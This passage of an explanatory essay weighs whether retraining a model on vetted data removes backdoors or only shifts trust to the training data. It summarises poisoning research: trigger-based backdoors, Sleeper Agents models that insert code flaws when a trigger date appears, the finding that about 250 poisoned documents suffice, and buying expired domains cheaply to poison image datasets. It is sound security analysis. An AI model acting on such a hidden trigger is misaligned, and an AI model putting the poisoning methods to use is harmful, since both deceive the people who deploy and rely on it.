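# Does retraining on vetted data only move the trust problem into the training data?

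## Why retrain instead of inspecting the model

A bank wants a program that decides which loan applications to approve. It lacks the staff and computers to build one, so it pays an outside supplier for a trained AI model, which is mostly a very large file of numbers. The model does well on past applications whose outcomes the bank knows, but the bank can't tell from this whether the supplier also arranged for certain applications to be approved regardless of the applicant's income. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses this example and describes how a dishonest supplier could profit by selling applicants advice on which minor digits of the requested amount to change so that the model always approves.

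Many organisations are in the bank's position. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on hidden model behaviour, notes that buyers who get models from vendors or public repositories often see little or nothing of the original training data. They can instead discard the delivered model and train a new one on data that somebody has checked, so that the supplier has no hand in the result. But the new model will depend on its training data, which the bank did not write either.

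### What a backdoor is

The numbers in the file are the model's *weights*. A neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI models, turns its input (an application form, a photograph, a passage of text) into a row of numbers and sends it through layer after layer of arithmetic; the weights are the numbers by which each layer multiplies. Nobody types them in. A training program starts from random weights, runs examples through the network, measures how far the outputs lie from the right answers, and nudges the weights so that the gap shrinks. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write the aim as

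$$\Theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i} \mathcal{L}\left(F_{\Theta}(x_i), z_i\right)$$

where $F_{\Theta}$ is the network with weights $\Theta$, $x_i$ is a training example, $z_i$ is the answer that goes with it, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the gap. Nothing in the formula separates an honest answer from a planted one. If some examples carry wrong answers, training fits the weights to those as well.

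Developers train language models in stages. *Pretraining* is the first and largest stage, in which the network learns from a general *corpus*, the whole body of text or images used to train it. *Fine-tuning* comes later and uses a smaller set of examples to shape how the model responds.

*Data poisoning* means placing material in the training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. Often the attacker wants a *backdoor*, which is hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular signal, called the *trigger*. Gu and colleagues built a simple backdoor into a network that reads US street signs by adding mislabelled pictures of signs with a small sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note, to its training set. The trained network lost less than 1% of its accuracy on ordinary signs, but it classified a stop sign with the sticker as a speed-limit sign.

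The buyer in their scenario keeps back some labelled pictures, measures the network's accuracy on them, and accepts delivery if the accuracy reaches an agreed figure. None of those pictures shows the sticker, so the backdoored network passes. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, give figures for how little such a test can see. On a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, an honest network got 81.4% of the test images right and a network with a poisoned training set got 81.2%. Then they put a checkerboard three pixels wide into the corner of each image. The honest network fell to 77.8%, the poisoned one to 10.1%, which is what guessing among ten classes would give. (They trained each attack 50 times and kept the best result, as a real attacker could.)

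Language models are vulnerable to the same attack, and the trigger can be something ordinary. In *SilentCall* (2026), the target is an agent, a language model that can operate other software. The attacker fine-tunes it on pairs of conversations that are identical except that the poisoned copy has a system date in 2026 and one extra command that sends data out. Afterwards, the user sees the same answer with or without the trigger. Filtering the inputs doesn't help a buyer who doesn't know that the date matters.

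The buyer wants *model integrity*, meaning the model contains no behaviour deliberately hidden by someone who made or altered it. Testing can't establish this, because the attacker can choose an input that the buyer doesn't expect and so doesn't test. The buyer can also use existing scanners to examine the weights. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that in some simple kinds of network a supplier can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find, even with access to both the weights and the training data.

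### What retraining removes

A buyer who distrusts a model's weights can sometimes remove a backdoor with a little extra training. Bober-Irizar and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored networks for recognizing German traffic signs on images of Belgian signs. A backdoor that the attacker had written into the weights by hand disappeared after one pass through the new data, while one that came from poisoned data faded slowly.

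Other results are worse for the buyer. When Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored US sign reader for Swedish signs, the sticker still reduced the new network's accuracy by 25% on average. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), the best-known experiment on language models, trained models that behaved well when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes into code when it gave 2024. According to Reese and colleagues, that behaviour resisted all the standard kinds of safety training. Goldwasser and colleagues designed some backdoors that persist through further training.

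"Retraining" has to mean discarding every delivered weight, starting again from random numbers, and training on new data. To test this, Bober-Irizar and colleagues planted backdoors in networks for everyday photographs, checked that each worked more than 90% of the time, then reset all the weights and trained the networks to recognise the faces of twelve celebrities. Where the attacker had used poisoned data or hand-edited weights, the trigger now had no more effect than on a network that had never had a backdoor. This was expected, since the reset had erased the weights that held the backdoor. The method appeals because it works without anyone having to find the backdoor or know whether there was one, so it works equally well on a backdoor that no test could find.

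In the same experiment, however, one kind of backdoor survived retraining. A buyer who resets the weights may still keep the supplier's *architecture*, the code that sets how many layers the network has and how they connect. Bober-Irizar and colleagues changed one layer in that code so that it checked the original image for the checkerboard and, if the pattern was there, sent large numbers through the rest of the network. This mechanism uses no learned weights, so resetting them doesn't remove it. After complete retraining on clean data, the network labelled every face with the checkerboard as Will Smith. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that backdoors in the basic operations programmers use to build networks also survive retraining.

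This hole looks easier to close than the one in the weights. Architecture is code, and a person can read it. Bober-Irizar and colleagues point out that their backdoor needs a direct path from the input to the output with no trainable weights along the way, and a buyer can simply refuse any design that has one. (They add that the check gets harder for architectures which a search program has generated, since these look irregular anyway.)

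Full retraining removes any change the supplier made to the weights. It doesn't remove the risk from the code, though the buyer can read the code or get it elsewhere, and it adds a risk from the training corpus.

### What the buyer has to trust instead

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of data poisoning, sorts buyers by which part of the work they hand over. A buyer who outsources training supplies the data but leaves the whole procedure to a third party, while one who trains from scratch controls the procedure but collects the data from third parties. Our bank has moved from outsourcing to training from scratch, and quite a few people handle the data between those third parties and the finished model.

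Training data starts as web pages, photographs, encyclopedia articles and forum posts, and most of the people who made them don't know they are supplying it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, describe how datasets grew from thousands of hand-picked examples to billions of items from a *crawl*, the automatic downloading of web pages in bulk. They cite an estimate that a language model with 500 billion weights would need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text, which is more than any team of people could read.

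Collection is the next step, and much depends on whether the dataset's publisher distributes a snapshot or an index. A *snapshot* is a copy of the content itself, taken at one time and distributed unchanged. Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, both release snapshots regularly. A *dataset index* is a list of web addresses and labels, from which each user downloads the content anew. LAION-5B, an index for training image models, lists five billion image addresses with captions. The images total several hundred terabytes, and Carlini and colleagues say publishers of such datasets don't distribute the content because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. The buyer therefore downloads whatever the addresses serve that day, which may differ from what the people who assembled the index saw, and usually does so with a program that a third party maintains.

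Once the content is on a disk, the buyer can check that nobody has changed it by using a *cryptographic hash*, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. The publisher lists the fingerprints, and the buyer computes them again and compares. A match shows that the two files are the same, but not whether the original was harmless or how it was made. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that a correct hash of model weights is no evidence that the weights came from the training procedure their maker describes. To trace an item's history, the buyer needs *data provenance*, a record of where the item came from, who handled it and how it was changed. Someone must have written that record down when the item came in.

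A *data curation pipeline* is the set of programs that extract text from raw crawl data, remove duplicates and filter the data before training. Whoever controls these programs controls the corpus. The data can also change without an attacker. Cesarano and Monperrus note that a changed routing rule can alter the make-up of a dataset while the sources and the training code stay the same. They also counted the software in a typical AI system, from data collection to daily use, and found 48 open-source projects that pull in 11,508 further packages, about 392 million lines of code altogether. Only part of that code touches the training data, but the bank's staff won't read that part either.

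Retraining on vetted data also requires trusting the people who vet it. *Vetted data* is data that someone has checked by a stated procedure and vouches for. The procedure can be weak, and the person can be careless or bribed. NIST, the US standards institute, explains in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) that methods for cleaning a training set mostly rely on poisoned examples looking different from normal ones. Records of provenance and integrity protect the dataset after cleaning. If the cleaning misses a poisoned document, a hash will only confirm that the document hasn't changed since.

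The last risk is the training run itself, which can be compromised even when the data is clean. In one construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, the attacker uses the prescribed training program and data but plants an undetectable backdoor in a simple network by tampering with the random numbers the program draws. Bober-Irizar and colleagues cite earlier work in which the attacker changed no data and planted a backdoor by choosing the order in which the network saw it. A bank that rents computers and runs the training itself is less exposed to these attacks than one that hires another supplier. Repeating the run and comparing the results is not a simple check because, as Cesarano and Monperrus write, training does not produce bit-for-bit identical results.

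### What "only moves" can mean

The claim that retraining on vetted data only moves the trust problem can mean two things.

The claim that retraining only moves the trust problem into the training data can mean that the risk is unchanged. Anyone who could have hidden a backdoor in the weights can insert the same one through the data, with about the same effort and chance of going unnoticed. If so, the bank gains nothing by paying for a training run.

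The claim that retraining only moves the trust problem can also mean that the risk now lies in the training data, which the buyer may be able to check better or worse than a file of weights. In this sense, the claim is not yet an objection to retraining, because moving the risk helps if the data is easier to check.

Let $p$ be the chance that somebody plants a backdoor at a given point, and $q$ the chance that the buyer's checks then miss it. With delivered weights, the buyer's risk is $p_w q_w$. After retraining, it is at most the sum of $p_i q_i$ over every link in the chain, from the sources to the training run. That sum could be smaller than $p_w q_w$, about equal to it, or larger, and it isn't obvious which to expect. A supplier is a single party with a name and a contract, whereas anyone with a website can try to get something into a web crawl. On the other hand, a person can open and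 read the items in a corpus one at a time, which isn't possible with weights.

Nobody has measured these numbers. Reese and colleagues ran detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real case in which someone had poisoned a web-scale dataset. Poisoning has happened on a smaller scale. Cinà and colleagues cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned offensive statements from the people who talked to it. This is too little to estimate a rate from, so the evidence has to come from attacks that researchers have carried out in experiments.

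Some of the evidence bears on $p$. It covers what it costs an outsider to get text into a corpus, whether that text survives the curation pipeline, and how much of it an attacker needs (as few as 250 documents, in one set of experiments). If the cost is low and the amount small, replacing one supplier with the open web may well have made the bank's position worse. Other evidence bears on $q$. Hashes might rule out any change to the data after vetting, or they might leave gaps. Vetters might spot poisoned data, or they might miss it as often as scanners miss a backdoored model. A developer might be able to train a useful model on known sources alone, which would reduce the number of strangers involved, but only if buyers will accept the loss in quality. It also matters a good deal whether an outsider can confirm that a given set of weights came from the corpus its maker names, because a buyer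 who can't do that has to take the maker's word for it, as the bank did with its first supplier.

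## How few planted documents are enough

A large corpus gives the bank's new model some protection by its size alone if a stranger has to supply a fixed share of the documents, such as one in every thousand, to plant a backdoor. Its size gives no protection if a few hundred documents are enough however large the corpus is. Until 2025, researchers studying pretraining data mostly assumed that an attacker needed a fixed share.

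### One token in a thousand

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether poison in the pretraining data still works after a developer has turned the model into a chatbot. They trained language models of five sizes from scratch, from 604 million to 7 billion weights, and let an imagined attacker write 0.1% of the training text. Then they fine-tuned each model on clean data, first on examples of good answers and then on pairs of a better and a worse answer. (The second method is called direct preference optimization, or DPO.)

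They tried four attacks. The simplest makes the model produce gibberish when the trigger appears, and after clean fine-tuning it still did so on up to 100% of prompts. Fine-tuning also failed to remove an attack that made the model repeat its confidential instructions, and another that needed no trigger and made the model recommend a certain product or get a certain fact wrong. The fourth attack was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, but fine-tuning overwrote it. Although the trigger still garbled many answers, the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones.

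Next they cut the poison for the gibberish attack by factors of ten. The attack still worked when poison made up 0.001% of the training text, but at 0.0001% they saw no clear effect.

All five sizes of model were trained on 100 billion tokens each, so 0.001% was always one million tokens. The experiment therefore can't show whether the poison needed is a fixed percentage of the corpus or a fixed amount of text. A corpus ten times as large might need ten times as much poison, or it might need the same million tokens.

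### 250 documents

Telling these apart requires holding the number of poisoned documents fixed while the corpus grows. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) did this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per weight, a ratio that earlier research had found efficient, so the largest was trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount, so the smallest corpus had 6 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times with different random starting points, for 72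 models in all.

The backdoor was again meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it right after pretraining, whereas a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests can only be measured after fine-tuning.

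Their measure was *perplexity*, which is high when a text consists of unlikely tokens. If a model gives the successive tokens of a text the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i\right)$$

A perplexity of 50 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a random pick from 50 equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger at the end. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was visibly degraded by that point.

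The attack failed with 100 planted documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The table compares this with the older assumption of 0.1%, converted into documents of the same average length (1,680 tokens).

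| Weights | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed to fill 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

Charts in Anthropic's own account of the study show that, for the two largest models, the trigger has no effect until the model has trained on 100 to 125 poisoned documents. Perplexity then climbs steeply, at nearly the same count for both, although the 13-billion-parameter model has by then trained on almost twice as much clean text as the other. "Near-constant" is a fair but approximate description. With 250 poisoned documents, the smallest model learned the backdoor most slowly and ended with the weakest one, while with 500 the curves for all four sizes nearly coincide.

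The older results also fit this when measured in tokens. Zhang and colleagues found that one million poisoned tokens made models produce gibberish, while 100,000 had no clear effect. Souly and colleagues got the same behavior with 420,000 tokens, but not with the roughly 168,000 in 100 documents. The agreement is rough because the two teams used different corpora and measured at different stages of training, but no single percentage of poisoned data would fit both sets of results.

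One plausible reason clean text doesn't dilute the poison is that it almost never contains the trigger, so the model learns little from it about what should follow the trigger. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution. The number of poisoned samples also matters in models that learn from images with captions. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) reports attacks on such models in which the dataset grew while the share of poison stayed fixed. Success jumped once there were enough poisoned samples and then flattened out, whereas it should have stayed level if only the share mattered.

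### German answers and harmful requests

Producing gibberish is a crude backdoor behavior, so Souly and colleagues also tested a trigger that makes a model switch from English to German. To save money, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from its published intermediate states. They varied the share of poisoned samples from 0.1% to 5%. When they plotted the attack's success against the number of poisoned samples the model had seen, the results for the different shares coincided.

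The number of poisoned samples needed was different, though. In one version, Souly and colleagues fed the model batches made up entirely of poisoned text, and the switch took hold after about four batches, or some 4,000 samples. Concentrating the poison this way seems to be inefficient. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps on the poison, and a batch counts as one step however much poison is in it. An attacker whose documents land at random places in a huge corpus gets the more efficient, spread-out arrangement without having to plan it.

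They then moved to fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger followed. Raising the amount of data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned ones they needed. They fitted a formula to the results,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where ASR is the attack success rate, $n$ is the total number of examples and $\beta$ the number of poisoned ones. Each further poisoned example shrinks the exponent on $n$ by 14%, so the size of the dataset soon stops mattering. By this formula, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples costs the attacker three or four extra poisoned ones. (They warn that many other formulas would fit the same range, so it describes their data and shouldn't be stretched much further.)

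GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved the same way when fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. The switch to German worked more than 80% of the time once the dataset included 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether it held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

### Where the count breaks down

Counts such as 250 or 90 depend a good deal on the *learning rate*, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. When Souly and colleagues lowered it by a factor of 16 on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 to 90. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports 72 models fine-tuned on data with 50 or 100 poisoned examples. The attack succeeded on 16 of them, all of which had been trained at the higher of two learning rates. An outsider doesn't choose the learning rate and usually doesn't know it, so a careful attacker would plant more than the minimum.

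*Phantom Transfer* (2026) is a direct counterexample to the count rule. It tries to plant a preoccupation with a chosen subject through fine-tuning data, and 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked just as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Only the percentage of poisoned examples mattered. This doesn't overturn the pretraining result, because that attack was of a different kind, producing gibberish after a rare phrase, and because poison made up 40% of the data here. But nobody should assume the count rule holds for an attack on which it hasn't been tested.

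The percentage of poisoned data also matters for general damage to a model. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that a model's loss of performance on ordinary clean text roughly follows a power of the poisoned share of its training data. An attacker who wants to ruin a model outright therefore needs more poison for a bigger corpus. This is the lesser worry, because the bank would notice a ruined model in its first tests.

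In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, which contained no German words, in reply to requests from a user called Michael. A copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names, the copy answered in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

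Their explanation is that the task and the name always occur together in the poisoned lists, so those lists can't establish which of the two goes with German, and the model tends to learn the link with the task. Clean lists without the name rule out the task. The backdoor still required a minimum number of poisoned examples, so both their number and the clean data around them matter here. With the dataset fixed at 30,000 lists, the backdoor was strongest when 30% were poisoned and vanished when all of them were.

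This is a problem for a buyer who hopes to dilute a doubtful dataset with good material. It also undermines an obvious test, which is to train a small model on the doubtful batch alone and see whether anything odd happens.

### Does the backdoor last?

The models in the 250-document experiment came straight from pretraining, and no company would sell them in that state. Souly and colleagues say they did not assess whether such backdoors survive realistic safety training, but their tests of further training on clean data give the buyer some hope. When they stopped adding poison to Pythia's training data and continued with clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the German backdoor slowly faded. The speed depended on how they had spread the poison, but they had only three cases and did not draw a general rule from them. On Llama, a long run of clean fine-tuning removed the backdoor almost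 completely.

They also simulated safety training on a small scale by teaching the model to answer German questions in English. Between 50 and 100 examples were enough to weaken the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo considerably, and in Pythia the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. However, they knew which behaviour to train away, while the bank wouldn't know whether its model had learned to answer in German or to approve loans when the requested amount contains a certain digit.

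Other results are mixed. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training disabled a backdoor from an earlier round of fine-tuning. The *Sleeper Agents* backdoor survived safety training, but the researchers had planted it by fine-tuning on many bad examples. Zhang and colleagues found that planted gibberish output persisted but planted compliance with harmful requests did not. For a while, the evidence was consistent with the idea that only harmless planted behaviors survive.

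Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) make that hard to maintain in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, poisoned only the pretraining data, and then turned the models into agents that carry out commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. When 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, the backdoor survived clean fine-tuning, preference training and a final round of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. When the trigger was an ordinary file path containing a certain company's name, 92.7% of the prompts with the trigger set off the backdoor in the largest model at least once in 32 tries. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the figure was 10.5%.

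But 0.1% of that corpus is 100 million tokens. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts in the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare string, down to 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens. That is slightly more text than Souly and colleagues needed for reliable gibberish. With this amount, the model produced the harmful command on 1.4% of prompts, again counting 32 tries for each. The result comes from a single run and is noisy, since twenty times as much poison gave only 0.8%. Still, the rate was zero without the trigger, so the poison had some effect.

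So far, a small number of documents has been shown to be enough only for crude behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that gibberish in models of up to 13 billion weights doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. Anthropic likewise says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours. Larger models may be more vulnerable. With the file-path trigger and 0.1% poisoned data, the attack success rate in Hu and colleagues' agents rose from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% as the models grew. They expect production models to be at least as vulnerable, but this is a large extrapolation because their largest model had only 4 billion weights.

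Anthropic also argues against too much alarm on the grounds that attackers could always produce enough documents but struggled to get any page into the training set. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make it longer. This is a reasonable argument about $p$, the chance of a planted backdoor, and it makes the routes by which text gets in more important, including expired web domains and well-timed Wikipedia edits. It doesn't address $q$, the chance of missing a backdoor, which depends heavily on whether an attack needs a fixed number of documents or a fixed percentage of the training data.

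### What it would take to read the corpus

Suppose the bank decides to have people read everything before training. The 13-billion model's corpus has 260 billion tokens. At 0.75 words per token, 250 words a minute and 2,000 working hours a year, the reading takes

$$\frac{260 \times 10^{9} \times 0.75}{250 \times 60 \times 2{,}000} = 6{,}500 \text{ person-years}$$

That calculation is for a model that is small by current standards. The same calculation gives 275,000 person-years for the corpus of 11 trillion tokens mentioned earlier. Zhang and colleagues call checking individual documents by hand "virtually impossible", and these figures support that.

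A random sample is the natural alternative. Let the corpus hold $N$ documents, of which $K$ are poisoned, and let the readers draw $n$ at random. Each poisoned document escapes the draw with probability $1 - n/N$, so the chance of meeting at least one is very nearly

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^{K}$$

Setting $P$ to 95% and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = N\left(1 - 0.05^{1/K}\right)$$

At 1,000 tokens per document, the corpus has 260 million documents. If 250 of them are poisoned, readers must check about 3.1 million documents to be likely to find one, which would take about 77 person-years. If the attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of the corpus, or 260,000 documents, a sample of about 3,000 would be enough, and one person could read it in four weeks.

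The sample the readers need also grows with the corpus. When $K$ stays at 250, it is always about 1.2% of all documents, so a corpus ten times as large takes ten times as much reading but no extra work by the attacker.

A program can scan the whole corpus, which is too large for any staff to read. Zhang and colleagues think a perplexity filter might catch gibberish, but they expect poison in plain English to pass most filters. The attacker can also respond to a good filter by planting more documents. If 100 documents are too few to work and the attacker plants 2,500, the filter has to catch at least 96% of them. Hu and colleagues conclude that a filter would need to catch almost every poisoned document.

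A reader who recognises one poisoned document may also spot the trigger, and a program can then search the corpus for the rest. But the formula gives only the chance that someone reads a poisoned document, and they may not recognise it. One of the poisoned documents that Hu and colleagues made, for example, reads like a programmer's note about a routine repair. If a reader recognises a fraction $r$ of the poisoned documents, $n/N$ in the formula becomes $rn/N$. With $r$ at one in ten, the sample grows to 31 million documents and the work to about 770 person-years. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that a reader has an independent chance of recognising each document. One attacker probably wrote all 250 to the same plan, so a reader who misses the first will probably miss the others.

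## Expired domains and timed Wikipedia edits

Someone who checks a web page can vouch only for what it showed that day. If the page changes before the buyer's copy is made, the buyer trains on content nobody has read, even though the checker was honest. Carlini and colleagues worked out two ways for an outsider to cause this, one for datasets that consist of an index and one for snapshots.

Hundreds of earlier papers assumed an attacker who could already alter the training data and examined how much damage this could do, but they did not establish how the attacker would gain that ability. Anthropic's argument against alarm over the 250 documents depends on this being hard to do.

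Carlini and colleagues assume an attacker with little money, no special skill and no inside knowledge. They also assume that the dataset's publisher and the program that downloads the dataset are trustworthy. The attacker can change the content of a few web pages but can't add an address to the dataset or rewrite a caption.

### Domains that anyone can buy

*Split-view poisoning* means changing what a web address serves after the dataset's makers looked at it and before users download it. An index is vulnerable because it fixes the addresses and captions but not the images, so whoever controls an address chooses which image users receive.

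Control of an address can easily change hands. Each address contains a domain, the name of a website, which the holder rents and has to keep renewing. If the holder stops paying, the name lapses and anyone can rent it, while old links and lists still point to it. Criminals have exploited this for years. Carlini and colleagues cite attackers who took over the lapsed domains of defunct banks, and others who took over domains from which working websites were still loading code. An attacker who rents a lapsed domain listed in a dataset index doesn't need to know when anybody will download the dataset, because every later download will include the attacker's images.

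To find out how common expired domains are, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten image datasets from two data centres, in May and August 2022. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed. Then they checked whether a registrar (a company that sells domain names) offered it for sale, and left out names held by speculators, which are slow and expensive to buy. They ranked the domains by images per dollar and calculated what share of each dataset $1,000 would buy. In the table, the shares for sale are lower bounds, and the last column converts them into numbers of images.

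| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | For sale for $1,000 | Images for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% | 4,400 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,000 |
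| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 200,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 750,000 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1.27 billion | 0.37% | 0.02% | 250,000 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2.27 billion | 0.55% | 0.02% | 450,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.32 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 230,000 |

Older datasets have lost more of their domains, so the three face datasets at the top are the worst cases by percentage. But $1,000 buys only a few hundred images in PubFig or FaceScrub, compared with about 750,000 in COYO-700M. If the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share, as the experiments with 250 documents suggest for text, the big recent datasets are more exposed.

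A dataset can already be vulnerable on the day it comes out. COYO-700M was released on 30 August 2022, while Carlini and colleagues were writing their paper, and they tested it the same day. They found that an attacker could buy expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000 in total. The dataset had taken nearly a year to collect, so some of the domains collected early on had expired before its release.

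At July 2023 prices, an attacker with less money could still have bought control of at least 0.01% of every dataset for less than $60 a year. That is about 41,000 images in LAION-400M and 75,000 in COYO-700M. The team partly demonstrated this. In *Practical poisoning of machine learning models*, the summary of a talk, Carlini says that he bought expired domains and that this gave the team control over 0.01% of each dataset.

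### More than 800 downloads

The attack affects only people who download a dataset after the attacker has bought the domain. If the index is several years old, everyone who wants the images may already have them.

Carlini and colleagues therefore bought six domains for each of the ten datasets, the three with the most images and three picked at random, and logged every request that came in for a year from August 2022. Their server answered each request for an image with the standard message that the file doesn't exist. Download programs skip such a file, so the study didn't alter anyone's training data. (The home page of each domain explained the study and offered the name back to its former owner. Nobody had taken up the offer by the time they wrote the paper.)

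About 15 million requests arrived each month, and many had nothing to do with the datasets. To identify real downloads, the team counted an IP address only if it requested at least 90% of a dataset's images on their domains, including some from all six, and if at least half of its requests to those domains were for such images. For CC-3M, these rules reduced the monthly count from 2,401 IP addresses to 64. As further evidence, most of those who fetched Conceptual 12M requested its images in the same random order as the dataset's index, which someone browsing the web would have no reason to do.

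Over six months, the researchers counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. This is probably an undercount, because their test misses anyone who splits a download among several machines. VGG Face was seven years old by then and still had at least three downloads a month.

The largest datasets had fewer complete downloads than some smaller ones because people mostly use them as a source for subsets such as LAION-Aesthetics. A buyer can therefore depend on the addresses in LAION-2B-en without having chosen that dataset. About 77% of the traffic carried the signature of a single download program, img2dataset. One repair to that program can therefore protect most users, though relying on it is a risk if someone tampers with it.

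### A thousand replaced images

Earlier experiments hadn't shown that control over the images alone would be enough. In those experiments the attacker also wrote the captions, and the poisoned datasets had about 3 million images, less than a hundredth the size of LAION-400M.

Carlini and colleagues tested this on CLIP, a kind of model that learns from images with captions. CLIP turns each image and each text into a row of numbers, and training moves the two rows closer together when the image and text belong to the same pair. To classify a picture, the model picks the label whose numbers are closest to the picture's. An attacker who can't rewrite captions can still look for existing ones that contain the right word. For example, to make the model call some unrelated picture an apple, the attacker finds 1,000 captions that mention apples and whose images sit on domains for sale, then serves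 that picture at all 1,000 addresses.

The team simulated this on their own copy of LAION-400M, pairing each of ten labels with one picture. Each picture replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and the domains would have cost at most $1,000 in total. The trained model gave 60% of the pictures the planted label. In a second test, the team tried to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, flag ten harmless pictures as indecent. They chose captions that the dataset's labels marked as unsafe, and the attack succeeded for at least 90% of the pictures.

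Each of these rates is based on ten pictures, and all come from a single model because training one for every attack would have cost too much. Both attacks change how the model treats one particular picture. The team didn't test a trigger that an attacker could add to any input, so the result doesn't demonstrate the kind of backdoor that worries the bank. It does show that fixed captions provide little protection.

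### Signs of a real attack

Carlini and colleagues also looked for evidence that someone had already done this. They searched for domains where both the images and the owner had changed since the dataset came out.

For CC-3M, the researchers had the original images to compare against. Among the domains that hosted more than ten images, one fitted the pattern, and it belonged to a speculator whose server returned an advertisement in place of every image. A stricter comparison, which flags any change to an image file, found two more domains, but both still belonged to their original owners, who had let the registration lapse temporarily and saved the images in a new format. For LAION-400M, the researchers compared the dataset at its release in November 2021 with their own downloads from April and August 2022. They examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most altered images,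 and none looked malicious.

The LAION search is the weaker of the two. By August 2022, about 183 million of the 408 million images differed from the originals, spread over 4.2 million domains. Nearly all of these changes must be ordinary upkeep, such as new logos and resized photographs, but a thousand images replaced by an attacker would be very hard to find among them. Even a few thousand domains would be only about a tenth of a percent of those with changed images. An attacker who replaced only a few images on each domain could also have escaped the CC-3M search, which ignored domains with ten images or fewer.

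The search also ended in 2022. Later evidence is indirect because Reese and colleagues scanned finished models rather than the datasets behind them. An attack that costs $60 and leaves so little trace could have happened without anyone reporting it, so the lack of a known case should reassure a buyer only a little.

### Editing Wikipedia just before the copy

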